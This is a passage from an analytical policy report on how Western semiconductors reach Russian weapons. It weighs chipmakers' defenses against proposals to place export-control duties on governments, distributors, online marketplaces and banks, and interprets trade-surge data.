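AMD had the firmest evidence from its own records. It had answered trace requests since 2022, and Scurry said that the parts it traced were typically five to 15 years old and that it had not yet traced one to a date after the sanctions. Many were field-programmable gate arrays, chips that buyers can reconfigure for new purposes and that have an unusually long working life. She added that a newer part "could absolutely happen". AMD also couldn't trace parts with scratched-off numbers, and smugglers have most reason to remove the numbers from recent purchases.

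The other companies knew less. Rittener said the Intel parts he had seen were five to ten years old. Thompson said only that many of the parts Texas Instruments could trace were older. Michelle Stout of Analog Devices, which had not yet worked through its trace requests, told Johnson she would have to get back to him.

In February 2024, Spleeters testified that some components found in Russian weapons dated from before 2022, which implied that Russia had stockpiled them, but that his organization's investigators in Ukraine were now finding more that were made after the invasion (Capital News Service's *US components still found in Russian weapons against Ukraine, experts tell Congress* (2024)). He did not say what share of the total these newer components made up.

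The most detailed published manufacturing dates for weapon components come from a Kh-69 cruise missile that Ukrainian forces recovered in August 2024, and they partly support the companies. Markings indicated that Russia had built the missile between April and June that year. Conflict Armament Research sorted 466 of its components by year and country of manufacture. Russian companies had made 29 percent of the parts from 2021, but 90 percent of those from 2023 and 94 percent of those from 2024. Russian parts from 2023 made up 45 percent of the sample, so only about two dozen foreign parts came from that year. Most of the missile's foreign parts must therefore date from 2022 or earlier.

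Russia uses drones in much larger numbers, and the evidence from them points the other way. The drone that Ukrainian forces shot down in August 2026 was a jet-powered Geran-4 with seven parts made that year. According to The Kyiv Independent's *Freshly made European, American components found in Russian drones attacking Ukraine* (2026), only 12 of the drone's nearly 100 foreign parts had readable dates, all from 2024 or later. The newest were made about half a year before the drone was shot down. They included timing chips from January to March 2026 with the markings of CTS, an American company, and a February 2026 microcontroller attributed to the European company STMicroelectronics.

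Those findings have limits. Nobody could date the other 85 or so parts, and whoever relabels an old chip can put a new date on it. AMD and Conflict Armament Research have both found counterfeit chips. None of the makers the newspaper names for the 2026 parts was among the four that testified. But STMicroelectronics did not address the part when the newspaper sent it images, and Vishay, the American company whose name was on a February 2026 diode, offered no explanation. Recent parts have also turned up in other drones. *Russia's newest strike drones still depend on Western technology* (Shumlianskyi, 2026) reports parts from late 2025 and early 2026 in wreckage from the Geran-4 and the newer Geran-5. *Western-Made Parts in Russian Drones* (UNITED24 Media, 2026), from an outlet linked to the Ukrainian government, reports Western parts dated as late as 2025 in another drone.

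The old-stock argument was reasonable for many parts in 2024, but these weapons show that it can't explain the supply to Russia's drone factories in 2026. Because they are individual weapons, they don't establish what share of Russia's Western chips are new.

### Resale beyond the maker's contracts

Even a new chip may pass through several owners, and Thompson told the senators that diversion can happen "well beyond the original manufacturer's control or visibility". In her example, a chip goes to a company that makes a simple module, then to a larger module maker and then into a finished product, with false documents along the way. Some of the chips found in drones cost only a few cents and are easy to hide. Stout (2024), in *Testimony of Michelle Stout*, said that Analog Devices had found no case in which it or its distribution partners diverted products.

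A European maker of signal relays gave Conflict Armament Research a similar explanation in January 2025, after investigators traced one of its parts from a North Korean missile. The company said it mass-produced parts without serial numbers, sold them through many distributors for many civil uses, and could not track later sales, including those online. Ukraine's sanctions commissioner, Vlasiuk, also describes "a chain of three or four intermediaries", according to YAC News' *U.S. chips made in 2026 found in Russian attack drone* (2026), but he concludes that manufacturers should answer for their end users.

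The hardest cases for a chipmaker may be those with no obvious smuggler. According to Shumlianskyi, the Geran-4 and Geran-5 drones both use flight computers that a Chinese manufacturer builds specifically for Alabuga, the Russian plant that assembles the drones. The computers contain Western chips, and investigators found Texas Instruments processors on several circuit boards in both models. A Chinese electronics factory can be a real company with real products and a plausible need for processors, so it would pass a check on whether the customer exists. A chipmaker might catch the problem only by checking what the factory builds and for whom.

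Still, the companies' description of the route doesn't rule out problems in its early stages. Conflict Armament Research has traced hundreds of supply chains for different makers' parts, and many led back to a handful of large distributors. Hayes, an export-control consultant, says that the original manufacturer often has information that would expose an attempt to buy for a barred user, and that distributors typically lack it.

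One of the group's cases shows how much a company can learn from a customer's name. Investigators found parts from a European company in North Korean missiles that Russia fired at Ukraine in 2024. The company had legally exported them to a Hong Kong distributor, in consignments including one in 2017 and one in 2021, and the records named three Chinese wholesalers as customers. One wholesaler had taken part in trade shows between China and North Korea since at least 2009, and Kim Jong-il, then North Korea's leader, had reportedly visited it. Another was a customer for parts in missiles from both March and September 2024. Such links are easier to notice after a missile has landed, and the wholesalers may not have been the last buyers. But they were two sales from the manufacturer, and a company could find the link by asking its distributors for customer names and looking them up.

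Texas Instruments has also increased its direct sales from 35 percent of revenue in 2019 to 75 percent in 2023, and has cut its authorized distributors to eight. Thompson rightly presented this as evidence of good control. It also means that most of the company's sales no longer go first to distributors whose customers it can't see, so resale is a weaker excuse than it was in 2019.

### Buyers backed by a state

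The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), the American chipmakers' trade group, argues that the companies face an opponent with the resources of a state. SIA's *The Critical Effort to Combat Illicit Chip Diversion* describes Russia's decades of experience in building smuggling routes, cultivating middlemen and deceiving sellers. It says that such networks can evade even the most sophisticated screening, and that some countries treat routine customer checks as espionage. Scurry added that Russia takes "a volume approach". Ukraine's memorandum to the subcommittee named more than 60 manufacturers, so a buyer refused by one company can try another.

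Some front companies do belong to governments. The US Treasury says Iran's defense ministry ran Sahara Thunder, a company that helped finance the sale of thousands of drones to Russia. A compliance officer with a database subscription is poorly equipped to detect an organization like that. But Conflict Armament Research found that most intermediaries have no direct link to the Russian, Iranian or North Korean authorities. They are distributors and online retailers looking for a profit. A state may keep trying regardless, but a trader may decide the business isn't worth it after losing suppliers, waiting longer for goods or having to invent more paperwork.

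Stout concluded that stopping diversion completely is "nearly impossible". She is almost certainly right, and no serious advocate of new duties claims otherwise, but further duties might still reduce it, since existing measures seem to have helped despite being incomplete. In her testimony, Stout cited reports that Russia now pays much higher prices for American technology as evidence that export controls and company efforts are working. SIA credits early government restrictions and industry action with a 90 percent drop in chip exports to Russia.

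Whether larger duties would work depends on how easily buyers can go elsewhere. Suppose that traders place ten orders for Russia and present checks stop three. If better checks stopped five, Russia would receive five orders instead of seven, a fall of almost 30 percent. But if the traders could replace the two lost orders the next day through another distributor, the better checks would delay those orders by only a day. Scurry's point about the 60 manufacturers is a good reason to doubt what one careful company can do by itself, and also a reason to apply the same rule to all of them.

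### Companies that already do more than the law requires

The companies also argue that larger duties are unnecessary because they already do more than the law requires. Stout said that Analog Devices treats the law as "a floor, not a ceiling". It stopped all transactions in Russia after the invasion, including those still allowed, and has since refused sales to about 5,000 actual and potential customers, none of them on the Entity List at the time. Intel keeps its own list of parties it won't supply, and Rittener said that the company's program exceeds government standards. SIA calls this approach "compliance-plus" and says its members have forbidden customers to resell chips and asked riskier buyers for more detailed end-user statements.

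Opponents of larger duties worry that a fixed rule would make compliance worse. Stout warned against overregulation that blocks legitimate business, and asked the government instead for better information, more inspections abroad and pressure on online marketplaces. Thompson defended her company's opposition to the shareholder proposal for an independent report, saying it would distract the employees trying to stop the flow of chips to Russia. Johnson feared that the subcommittee would push the companies into an audit schedule that would not be "particularly effective either". The concern is fair, because employees filling in forms for auditors have less time to investigate suspicious orders.

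Stout's testimony also includes some of the best evidence against relying on goodwill. Certain low-technology chips fall outside the EAR if they never enter the United States, and she said that several US companies legally sell them to parties on the Entity List. Analog Devices told its distributors to stop, with one exception that it judged safe. The distributors replied that no other company had told them to do this. Buyers turned away by Analog Devices could therefore look for similar parts from competitors, and the company would lose the sales without keeping chips from anyone. A common rule would remove that disadvantage.

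The companies did not exceed expectations everywhere, as their record on trace requests shows. Rittener said that Intel had at first found the requests difficult to understand, given how it sells its products, and couldn't say when it began work on them. Stout said she hadn't known about BIS's free program reviews until she read the subcommittee's report. The law left these tasks optional, and these lapses would be the easiest for a rule to correct.

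### Lawful exporters and a failed strategy

Johnson (2024) argued more broadly that Congress was blaming companies for the failure of a policy. In his *Opening Statement of Ranking Member Ron Johnson* for the February 2024 hearing, he wrote that US sanctions had "failed spectacularly". Early forecasts had Russia's economy shrinking by about 10 percent in 2022, but it shrank by 1.2 percent and grew by an estimated 3.6 percent the next year. He attributed the failure partly to Russian evasion but mostly to the Biden administration's unrealistic expectations about what it could enforce. He added that the subcommittee had no evidence that American producers were violating export controls. Companies in countries such as Armenia, Turkey and Kazakhstan appeared to be importing the parts legally and then passing them on. At the September hearing, he said that blaming manufacturers ignored the real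 problem.

Economic growth is a poor measure of whether chip controls work, since a government can raise output by spending heavily on weapons, and Johnson himself linked Russia's growth to its war effort. He is right that a Turkish company can often import an amplifier lawfully, but not that it may then send the amplifier to Russia. His defense of the companies is strongest against Blumenthal's harshest language, such as "willful ignorance", because a company that has obeyed the law deserves a presumption of good faith. It is less relevant to whether Congress should change the law. Johnson also called the companies' slow response to trace requests disappointing, and urged them to comply and to act quickly if they found modern parts.

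The companies have also relied on the same defense of lawful trade in court. At a May 2026 hearing on the Ukrainian plaintiffs' suit, Texas Instruments' lawyer said that the companies sell lawful products that "somehow — we don't know how" ended up in Russian weapons (Curriden 2026, *Tech Companies Make Their Case for Dismissing Ukrainian Tort Lawsuits*). The plaintiffs' lawyer argued that the companies had failed to take ordinary care. When the judge asked how anyone would know what ordinary care was, the lawyer answered, "Expert testimony and common sense."

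If a jury decides years later what a careful chipmaker would have done, the chipmaker can't know in advance how many checks are enough, and it may stop selling to small customers in entire countries. This objection is much weaker against a specific rule, such as a deadline for answering trace requests or a requirement to collect point-of-sale data. A company can tell whether it has met such a rule, and its staff can still decide which suspicious orders to pursue.

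## The case for putting the duty on governments, distributors, online marketplaces and banks

Some people accept that too many American chips reach Russia but doubt that the makers are the right ones to stop them. They argue that diversion happens after the maker's sale, so the duty belongs with whoever is closer to the illegal shipment or knows more about it. Trade data supports the premise that diversion happens after the sale. Hilgenstock, Ribakova and colleagues (2024) calculate in *Using the financial system to enforce export controls* that countries with export controls on Russia directly shipped 50.9 percent of its imports of high-priority goods, by value, in 2021 and 5.7 percent in 2023. By then mainland China and Hong Kong were shipping about three-quarters.

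The companies closest to Russia are the hardest to regulate from Washington. A trader in Hong Kong may know exactly where its amplifiers are going, but American officials can do little to it beyond cutting off its supply. A chipmaker is easier to regulate but knows much less. Most proposals therefore focus on intermediaries, which may know more than the chipmaker and are easier to reach than the trader.

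### What government inspectors can do

BIS's most direct way to learn what happened to a shipment is an end-use check, in which an officer visits the foreign buyer to confirm that it is a real business and can account for the goods. The officer rates the visit favorable, unfavorable if there are signs of a violation, or unverified if, for example, nobody can find the company. BIS should then put a buyer with a bad rating on a watch list, and it may later restrict the buyer's purchases.

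In December 2024 the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reported that BIS could make few of these visits. The agency had a budget of $191 million and 11 export control officers in nine countries. In fiscal years 2022 and 2023 it made 1,304 checks related to Russian diversion. Only five were in Armenia and none were in Georgia, although the four chipmakers' exports to Armenia in 2023 were nearly 12 times their 2021 level. About a quarter of all BIS checks come back unfavorable or unverified.

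Where no officer covers a country, BIS sends two agents from the United States, who can make 25 to 30 checks in a week. BIS told the staff it could visit such a country only every two or three years. In one week in Georgia, two agents would have made at least five times as many checks as Armenia received in two years, so closing some of the gaps would have taken few resources.

BIS's core computer systems dated from 2006. Staff could search the licensing system for only one company at a time, and a search for "Inc." could miss a company that someone had entered as "Incorporated". To get a complete answer, several analysts ran overlapping searches and combined the results in Excel. Such searches are poorly suited to catching traders who change their names. BIS officials estimated that modern systems and the staff to run them would cost about $100 million.

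The Senate staff blamed Congress for much of this, because BIS's budget for its core export-control work had stayed flat since 2010 after adjusting for inflation. GAO, Congress's auditing agency, however, found that BIS's funding roughly doubled between fiscal years 2013 and 2024 and that its funded positions rose from 403 to 585. Both accounts could be true, because GAO's figures may not be adjusted for inflation and they include money for a new office that protects American communications technology. GAO also found that BIS had no long-term plan for how many people it needed.

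BIS has more money now. Congress gave it $235 million for fiscal year 2026, and the administration has requested $450 million and 1,077 positions for fiscal year 2027, according to Mondaq's *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*. A Senate bill released on November 12 would give BIS $414.2 million, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* (2026). That amount could still change considerably before the bill becomes law. For 2026, the House proposed $303 million, well above what Congress finally approved, according to Export Compliance Daily's *House Funding Bill Backs Big Budget Boost for BIS* (2025).

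Much of the new money would pay for enforcement. In *FY27 BIS Budget*, BIS's head, Kessler (2026), told a House committee in July that enforcement resources were "spread too thin". He asked Congress to raise the enforcement unit's budget from $122 million to $301 million, its positions from 299 to 669, and its officials abroad from 25 to 65. Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025) reported 12 overseas officers, so 25 is already an increase.

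The number of end-use checks has risen more slowly. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal year 2025 counts 1,840 in 73 countries, up from an average of about 1,500 a year in 2022 and 2023. Officers abroad made about 88 percent of the 2025 checks. If there were 12 officers, each made roughly 135 checks. At that pace, 65 officers could make nearly 8,800 a year.

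Even 8,800 checks could be effective against the more than 800,000 import transactions that Ribakova counted, because officers check companies, and a trader that fails a single check can lose all its American supply. A force of 65 officers could visit all 700 names on BIS's 2024 supplier list several times a year. The larger problem would be keeping up with traders who open new companies.

More officers would not fix BIS's follow-up, which two audits this year criticized. In May the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026) examined the 676 checks from fiscal years 2022 and 2023 that BIS's records labeled as mainly about Russia or Belarus. That is about half the Senate figure, probably because the label is narrower. Most of the staff who chose which companies to visit did not use BIS's official guide for doing so.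 One looked at shipments from the past year, and another went back five years. They went through millions of shipping records using manual searches and spreadsheets, which a senior BIS official compared to "finding a needle in a haystack".

Inspectors couldn't complete 94 of those 676 checks. BIS had left 15 of the companies concerned off its watch list and added 19 others only after the auditors asked about them. One company went on the list 706 days after BIS closed its check. BIS blamed its workload as sanctions on Russia increased. It also argued that the checks work, since almost 20 percent of the 676 had turned up a problem or an unverifiable buyer. That rate does suggest inspectors were visiting the right kinds of companies. But BIS chooses buyers it already suspects, so the figure is weak evidence of how much diversion it misses.

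The second audit, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026), covered China and Hong Kong, the main route for chips to Russia. BIS approved 642 checks on goods already shipped there between fiscal years 2020 and 2024, against more than nine million exports. BIS considers such comparisons unfair because most American exports fall outside its authority or pose little risk. It has a weaker defense for the 23 checks that nobody carried out, which its managers discovered only because of the audit.

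Blumenthal's staff, the Trump administration and Analog Devices have all asked for a better-funded BIS, and Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, urged Congress to approve this year's increase. But a larger BIS wouldn't necessarily spare chipmakers. In Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick argues that new agents would pay for themselves through fines. Agents with that aim would have good reason to investigate companies that can pay fines, which a front company in Hong Kong usually can't. Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides* also objects that the budget request contains nothing for guidance or outreach to exporters, the kind of government help that companies most often say they want.

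### A program for vetted distributors

Lawyers at Hughes Hubbard & Reed (2024) would give distributors the main responsibility. They reason that whoever hands goods to the next buyer is best placed to notice and prevent evasion. They propose that Congress fund a BIS-run pilot program for "validated" distributors and resellers of chips.

To join, a company would promise to keep records and follow compliance rules, certify its conduct, and accept reviews by US officials, which would be closer for riskier companies. BIS, military intelligence and industry representatives would design the program around parts recovered from weapons and known weak points in the supply chain. A chipmaker selling to a validated company would be legally presumed not to know of any evasion or be aware of a high probability of it. The lawyers expect this presumption to draw business to validated companies and so encourage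 others to join. Their models include BIS's Validated End-User program, which approves particular foreign buyers in advance, and the Global Entry scheme for trusted travelers.

Vetting should catch distributors that keep poor records or don't ask who their customers are. If brokers joined too, the program could show investigators who bought a chip after it left the authorized distributor, which is the record they most often lack. But brokers who supply Russia have no reason to apply, and a convincing front company can still fool an honest distributor. Vetting also can't prevent a customer from reselling the chips.

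BIS could probably manage the first tier of distributors, since even a large maker such as Intel has only a few dozen. There are far more independent resellers. Senate staff found that BIS reviewed the compliance plans of only four semiconductor-related companies between fiscal year 2022 and May 2024, so it would need many more reviewers. Approvals can also become outdated. In September 2025 BIS revoked Validated End-User authorizations in China, and it now calls earlier license-free shipments to foreign-owned chip plants there a loophole.

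The presumption of ignorance is the most doubtful part of the plan. It would remove most of a maker's legal risk, because liability for later diversion depends mainly on what the maker knew. Suppose a validated distributor's report shows a suspicious surge in orders from a new trading company. If nothing could rebut the presumption, the maker could read the report and keep shipping, but if the report itself could rebut it, the maker would be safer not reading the report. The lawyers do not say which version they intend.

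In 2023, an informant warned Texas Instruments about a customer of its largest distributor. The distributor, the kind of established company that would be likely to win validation, had checked the customer and let it through. A chipmaker with a presumption in its favor would have even less reason to look for such customers before an informant warned it.

Congress could keep the incentive and close most of this gap by attaching conditions. A maker might earn the presumption only if it collected and reviewed its distributors' point-of-sale data and answered trace requests, and lose it for any customer that BIS had warned it about. The program would then reward makers for checking, and those that wanted the legal protection would have to do much of what advocates of larger duties want.

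### Online marketplaces and better information

Analog Devices has proposed a broader division of the work. In September 2024 Stout asked the government to take five steps:

- give companies complete, translated information about bad actors, and have the Commerce Department combine data from several companies to find trends;
- warn companies about suspicious buyers before adding them to the Entity List;
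- teach online marketplaces to block problem listings automatically, and hold them accountable;
- pay for more BIS inspections in transit countries, with more of them unannounced;
- work with allies so that restricted buyers can't simply turn to another country's suppliers.

The first proposal is probably the most valuable. When a trader splits an order among six makers, only someone with all six makers' records can see the total. The government is the natural choice to combine them, because competitors may be reluctant to share customer lists. But the makers have to collect the records first, including their distributors' point-of-sale data.

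BIS's supplier lists already provide some of the early warning Stout wants. Earlier notice of Entity List additions would help honest sellers, though any leak would give traders time to stock up. The case for surprise inspections is stronger, because BIS ordinarily notifies foreign governments, companies or both before a check, which gives a front company time to rent an office and stock its shelves. Unannounced visits would still need the host government's consent, and the countries where they would be most useful may be the least willing to give it.

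Stout complains that Analog Devices has to ask marketplaces to remove listings one at a time, and that they often push back. She says the company has had some success but gives no figures. Marketplaces are better placed to act because they usually know who their sellers are and may know where buyers want goods delivered, while the chipmaker sees only the public listing.

Automatic filters would need careful design, because reselling genuine chips is usually legal. A manufacturer selling surplus amplifiers and a trader buying for a drone factory may use the same kind of listing. Blocking every amplifier listing would hurt repair shops and small manufacturers. A narrower rule could require marketplaces to verify sellers of high-priority chips, keep records of buyers, and block accounts that BIS names. It would reach only marketplaces with business or assets to lose in the United States or allied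 countries.

### Following the payments

A smuggler who avoids American inspectors still has to pay for the chips. Hilgenstock and colleagues, from the KSE Institute and the Brussels think tank Bruegel, propose that banks monitor trade in export-controlled goods and block illegal transactions, much as they already look for money laundering.

How much a bank knows about a purchase depends on how the buyer pays. If the bank finances the shipment, the paperwork often identifies the goods and the companies involved, as FREE Network notes in its summary of the proposal, so the bank could stop a suspicious purchase before the goods move. If the buyer simply transfers the money, the bank may see little more than two names and an amount. The proposal would therefore tighten disclosure rules so that banks receive item descriptions and customs codes.

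Governments can also act through the payment system in places where export inspectors have little power. Hilgenstock and colleagues observe that China wants to avoid exposure to American secondary sanctions, especially in its financial sector. These sanctions punish foreigners for dealing with sanctioned parties. A Chinese bank that depends on dollar payments may take an American warning more seriously than a small electronics trader would.

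The United States already uses a milder version of this idea. Since 2022, BIS and the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury unit that collects banks' reports of suspicious activity, have issued joint alerts about export-control evasion. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Controls Evasion Is Target of New Tool* describes how the alerts developed. The first, in June 2022, listed nearly two dozen red flags and the goods of most concern. The second, in May 2023, explained evasion methods and named nine high-priority customs codes. The third, that November, extended the effort beyond Russia and gave banks a code phrase to include in their reports so investigators could find them. BIS uses the reports in its investigations and to support additions to the Entity List.

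FinCEN issued a similar alert in September 2026 about aircraft parts for Iran. According to National Law Review's *FinCEN's Iranian Aviation Alert*, FinCEN told banks to watch for recently founded technology or logistics companies with unclear ownership, little online presence and residential addresses. A front company buying chips would often fit this description.

These alerts fall well short of the KSE and Bruegel plan because they don't require banks to check what every payment is for. They help investigators learn about suspicious payments, sometimes after the goods have gone. Winston & Strawn's *FinCEN and BIS Expand SAR Guidance for Export Control Evasion* warns that banks can still be liable themselves for violating the EAR.

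The banks' main objection is practical. A spokesperson for the European Banking Federation said no systematic method existed for finding such cases and, like the BIS official, compared the search to looking for a needle in a haystack (Soler and Schickler, 2024, *Russia's sanctions busting may call for change of approach, say analysts*). The objection has force because the average purchase is small and a bank clerk can't be expected to know which amplifiers fit a missile. Customs codes would help, but a smuggler who lies to a distributor about the end user can also lie to a bank about the goods.

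American policy is also moving away from heavier duties on banks. Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) reports that regulators have proposed focusing on "significant or systemic" failures, and that in August FinCEN ended the requirement for US companies to report their true owners. Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan* reports that FinCEN has also withdrawn a six-year-old plan to collect identifying information on smaller cross-border payments. The ownership change matters less for chip smuggling, since most of the known front companies are abroad. The withdrawn plan would have been more useful against a trader who splits purchases into small payments.

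### Whether these duties can replace the maker's

Most of the people behind these proposals would still hold chipmakers responsible. The Senate staff asked Congress to fund BIS and asked BIS to demand more of chipmakers. Hilgenstock and colleagues say that Western producers should also face "greater obligations to monitor and restrict their distribution networks". Hughes Hubbard & Reed's program comes closest to a true alternative, since one of its aims is to let chip companies spend their compliance money elsewhere.

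The argument for combining the duties is that each party has records the others lack.

| Party | What its records usually show | What they usually miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmaker | Its own sales and, if it collects them, its distributors' sales | Brokers' sales and other makers' customers |
| Distributor | A customer's orders, address and stated use | The same customer's orders elsewhere |
| Online marketplace | Sellers, listings and some buyers | Where the seller got the chips |
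| Bank | Who paid whom, and sometimes for what | The goods behind a plain transfer |
| BIS | American export records, trade data, bank reports and inspections | Many sales between foreign companies |

A trader who spreads an order across four distributors may look ordinary to each of them. The chipmaker can add the four orders together if all four distributors report to it. BIS may never see the orders, because many American-branded chips go from a foreign factory to a foreign distributor without crossing the US border. Moving the whole duty further down the chain would therefore give up one of the few chances to spot that trader early.

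Opponents can fairly answer that this reasoning would justify a duty on almost anyone who handles a chip or a payment. Four companies checking the same customer could also waste a lot of effort, especially if each assumes that the others are being careful. The least wasteful arrangement would be for each party to keep the records that only it can produce and give them to investigators on request. Some agency then has to combine those records, and even excellent records are of limited use if analysts have to do this by hand. The $100 million for modern computer systems may therefore do as much good as the extra officers.

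## What shipment surges to transit countries prove

Combining records helps only if investigators can recognize suspicious patterns in them. The best-known pattern is a surge, meaning a sudden rise in shipments to a country that used to buy few chips. Advocates of larger duties argue that the surges after Russia invaded Ukraine should have alerted chipmakers that their products were going to Russia. But most diverted chips seem to pass through Hong Kong and mainland China, where ordinary trade is so large that a surge is harder to see.

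### What four chipmakers shipped

The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations collected export data for 2021 through 2023 from four chipmakers. The data covered Russia and ten suspected routes to Russian buyers: Armenia, Belarus, China, Finland, Georgia, Hong Kong, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Turkey and Uzbekistan. The staff combined the companies' shipments by number of units, so a ten-cent part counts the same as a costly processor.

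The staff highlighted four countries. Kazakhstan received over 550 times as many units in 2023 as in 2021, Armenia nearly 12 times as many, Turkey 2.4 times and Finland 1.2 times. The staff had earlier found that exports to five countries nearly doubled from 2021 to 2022. The U.S. Senate (2024) published the counts for those five with a letter from Blumenthal to the commerce secretary. The 2023 counts below are estimates, calculated by multiplying each 2021 count by the staff's rounded figure.

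| Country | Units in 2021 | Units in 2022 | 2023 as a multiple of 2021 | Units in 2023 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kazakhstan | 1,936 | 1,918,771 | Over 550 | 1.06 million |
| Armenia | 13,259 | 372,414 | Nearly 12 | 159,000 |
| Georgia | 375 | 13,014 | – | – |
| Turkey | 14,523,007 | 31,574,164 | 2.4 | 34.9 million |
| Finland | 86,435,802 | 140,633,056 | 1.2 | 104 million |

Kazakhstan's 550-fold rise amounts to about 1.06 million extra chips. Turkey's 2.4-fold rise amounts to about 20 million, or 19 times as many. Georgia's total rose 34-fold, but from only 375 chips in 2021. Distributors commonly ship small chips by the thousand on reels, so a few reels were enough to produce that increase.

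The near doubling was an increase of 73 percent, from 101 million units to 174.5 million. Finland accounts for almost three-quarters of the increase and Kazakhstan for less than 3 percent. Finland is an EU member that enforces controls on Russia, and its exports in 2023 were only modestly above the 2021 level. The total is therefore weak evidence about the countries with the largest percentage increases.

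The staff warned that the combined figures do not show what each company shipped. One of the four might have supplied nearly all of Kazakhstan's chips and another none. The figures also exclude other manufacturers, so they do not measure a country's total chip trade.

In the staff's view, the rapid surges had "few ready explanations other than the war in Ukraine." That is probably right, but the war could also raise a country's imports lawfully. Some companies moved out of Russia and took their purchasing with them. A factory in Kazakhstan that used to buy from a Moscow distributor had to find another supplier, and its chips would then appear in Kazakhstan's import figures for the first time. The 1,936 chips from four of the world's largest chipmakers can hardly have met the needs of a country of about 20 million people, so many Kazakh buyers must already have been getting theirs through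 somewhere else.

Still, Kazakhstan has a small electronics industry, and most of the chips its people use arrive inside finished products. A thousandfold increase in shipments of loose chips within a year was a good reason for a manufacturer to ask who was buying them. Shipments to Kazakhstan and Armenia then fell by roughly half from 2022 to 2023. Companies may have started refusing suspicious buyers, or the buyers may have moved to other countries, and the totals can't show which.

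Looking only for surges can also miss diversion. The four companies' exports to mainland China and Hong Kong, the main route to Russia, were far larger than their exports to any other place on the list, but they fell each year from 2021 to 2023.

### Estimating the excess

Analysts can make a surge easier to interpret by estimating how much a country would have bought anyway:

*Excess shipments = observed shipments − (baseline shipments × growth factor in comparable countries)*

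The baseline is a normal year before the controls. The growth factor comes from countries with similar economies that are unlikely to be supplying Russia. If shipments to those countries grew by 10 percent from 2021 to 2023, the growth factor is 1.1. Turkey would then have bought about 16 million chips through ordinary trade, so its excess is 18.9 million. Kazakhstan would have bought about 2,100, so its excess is 1.06 million.

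If comparable countries had grown by 50 percent, Turkey's excess would drop to 13.1 million, while Kazakhstan's would barely change. This debatable assumption changes the Turkish estimate by almost six million chips, more than five times Kazakhstan's entire surge. Kazakhstan's excess is easy to establish but fairly small, while Turkey's could be much more important but is harder to establish, because Turkey also makes cars and household appliances and some of the growth may have been ordinary.

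Chips were scarce in 2021, and some of the deliveries in 2022 may have filled old orders. An average of several earlier years would therefore be a safer baseline than 2021 alone.

The formula can miss diversion completely in a large market. Suppose lawful sales to Hong Kong fell by 10 percent while new sales to smugglers added 2 percent of the old total. Shipments would fall by 8 percent overall, and the formula would show no excess unless comparable markets had shrunk by more than that.

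### Comparing records at both ends

Economists can rule out some innocent explanations by checking whether exports of goods that Russia can't buy directly rose more than exports of other goods. Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov (2024), in *Lost in transit and other ways of working around trade sanctions*, did this with monthly exports from the European Union and the United Kingdom to Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan between January 2017 and December 2023. These three countries belong to a customs union with Russia, so goods can move between members with few checks.

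They made three comparisons at once: exports before and after the sanctions, exports to these three countries and to the rest of the world, and exports of sanctioned and unsanctioned goods. If many Russian workers and companies had moved to Armenia, for example, its imports of all kinds should have risen, so only an additional rise in sanctioned goods would count as a sign of evasion.

Researchers found an additional rise of about 25 to 45 percent in shipments of sanctioned goods to transit countries, depending on the type of goods. Sanctioned and other goods had followed similar trends before the invasion, and the new routes appeared within two to four months of the sanctions. These results are good evidence that traders rerouted goods to Russia. The method may understate the total, because many Western companies also stopped selling unsanctioned goods to Russia, and traders could reroute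 those too. It is less able to rule out the possibility that relocated electronics companies in particular raised demand for sanctioned parts.

Chupilkin and colleagues also compared two records of the same trade. When a German company ships goods to Kyrgyzstan, German customs records an export and Kyrgyz customs should record an import. The totals never match exactly, because goods take time to arrive and import values include freight and insurance, but for the three countries they had been close for years. In 2022 the ratio of recorded imports to recorded exports fell by more than 40 percentage points, and it fell further in 2023. In each of those years, more than $2 billion of goods were missing from the import records.

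The most likely explanation is that many goods bound for Central Asia or Armenia through Russia never left Russia. For example, Armenia and Kyrgyzstan's recorded imports of certain vehicle parts had been between 89 and 110 percent of recorded exports, but fell to 30 percent. As a check, the economists examined EU trade with India, which shares no land border with Russia's customs union, and found no significant gap of this kind. After the EU banned the transit through Russia of goods with both civilian and military uses in February 2023, the problem eased for those goods relative to others.

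The three countries nonetheless replaced only a small part of Russia's lost trade. Extra exports of sanctioned goods to them from the EU, the UK and the United States came to about $5 billion from March to December of 2022 and 2023, and around half of that was probably lost in transit. The increase was less than 10 percent of the fall in direct EU and UK exports to Russia. *The Eurasian Roundabout* (Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov, 2025), a later version of the paper, again puts the share below 10 percent.

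For more than 450 products, however, the extra exports equaled more than half of the lost direct sales, and for laptops they exceeded the loss. Rerouting can therefore be substantial for one product even when the overall figure is modest. The rise was also smaller for goods often bought with letters of credit, which require banks to check the parties. This supports the idea of using banks to enforce the controls. The study covers far more than chips, and its product codes don't identify the buyers, so it can't show what any chipmaker should have known.

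The Institute of International Finance, a banking industry association, also found that rerouted trade only partly offset the fall in direct exports to Russia, according to bne IntelliNews' *Exports from the West to Central Asia boom*. It found that rerouting was most pronounced for the countries whose direct exports had fallen most, including Denmark, Finland, Britain and the United States.

In *Russian CHP Imports Tracker*, KSE Institute analysts Risinger and Hilgenstock (2026) found little evidence that allied exporters had rerouted high-priority goods through the customs union on a large scale. The main exceptions were discrete electronic components and wireless communications equipment. Nearly all the growth in the wireless category came from one customs code, for network switches and routers, and Sweden, the United States and Latvia were the main sources. The Netherlands, Russia's biggest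 supplier of this equipment before the war, had no such increase. Risinger and Hilgenstock did not attempt the same judgment for Hong Kong, the United Arab Emirates or Turkey, because those places import too much for a rise in trade to point to evasion.

### What Russian customs records add

Researchers can sometimes follow a chip beyond the transit country with a third source, Russian customs records. Russia no longer publishes detailed trade statistics, but records of individual shipments have leaked or gone on sale. These records can identify the foreign shipper, the Russian buyer and the brand of the goods.

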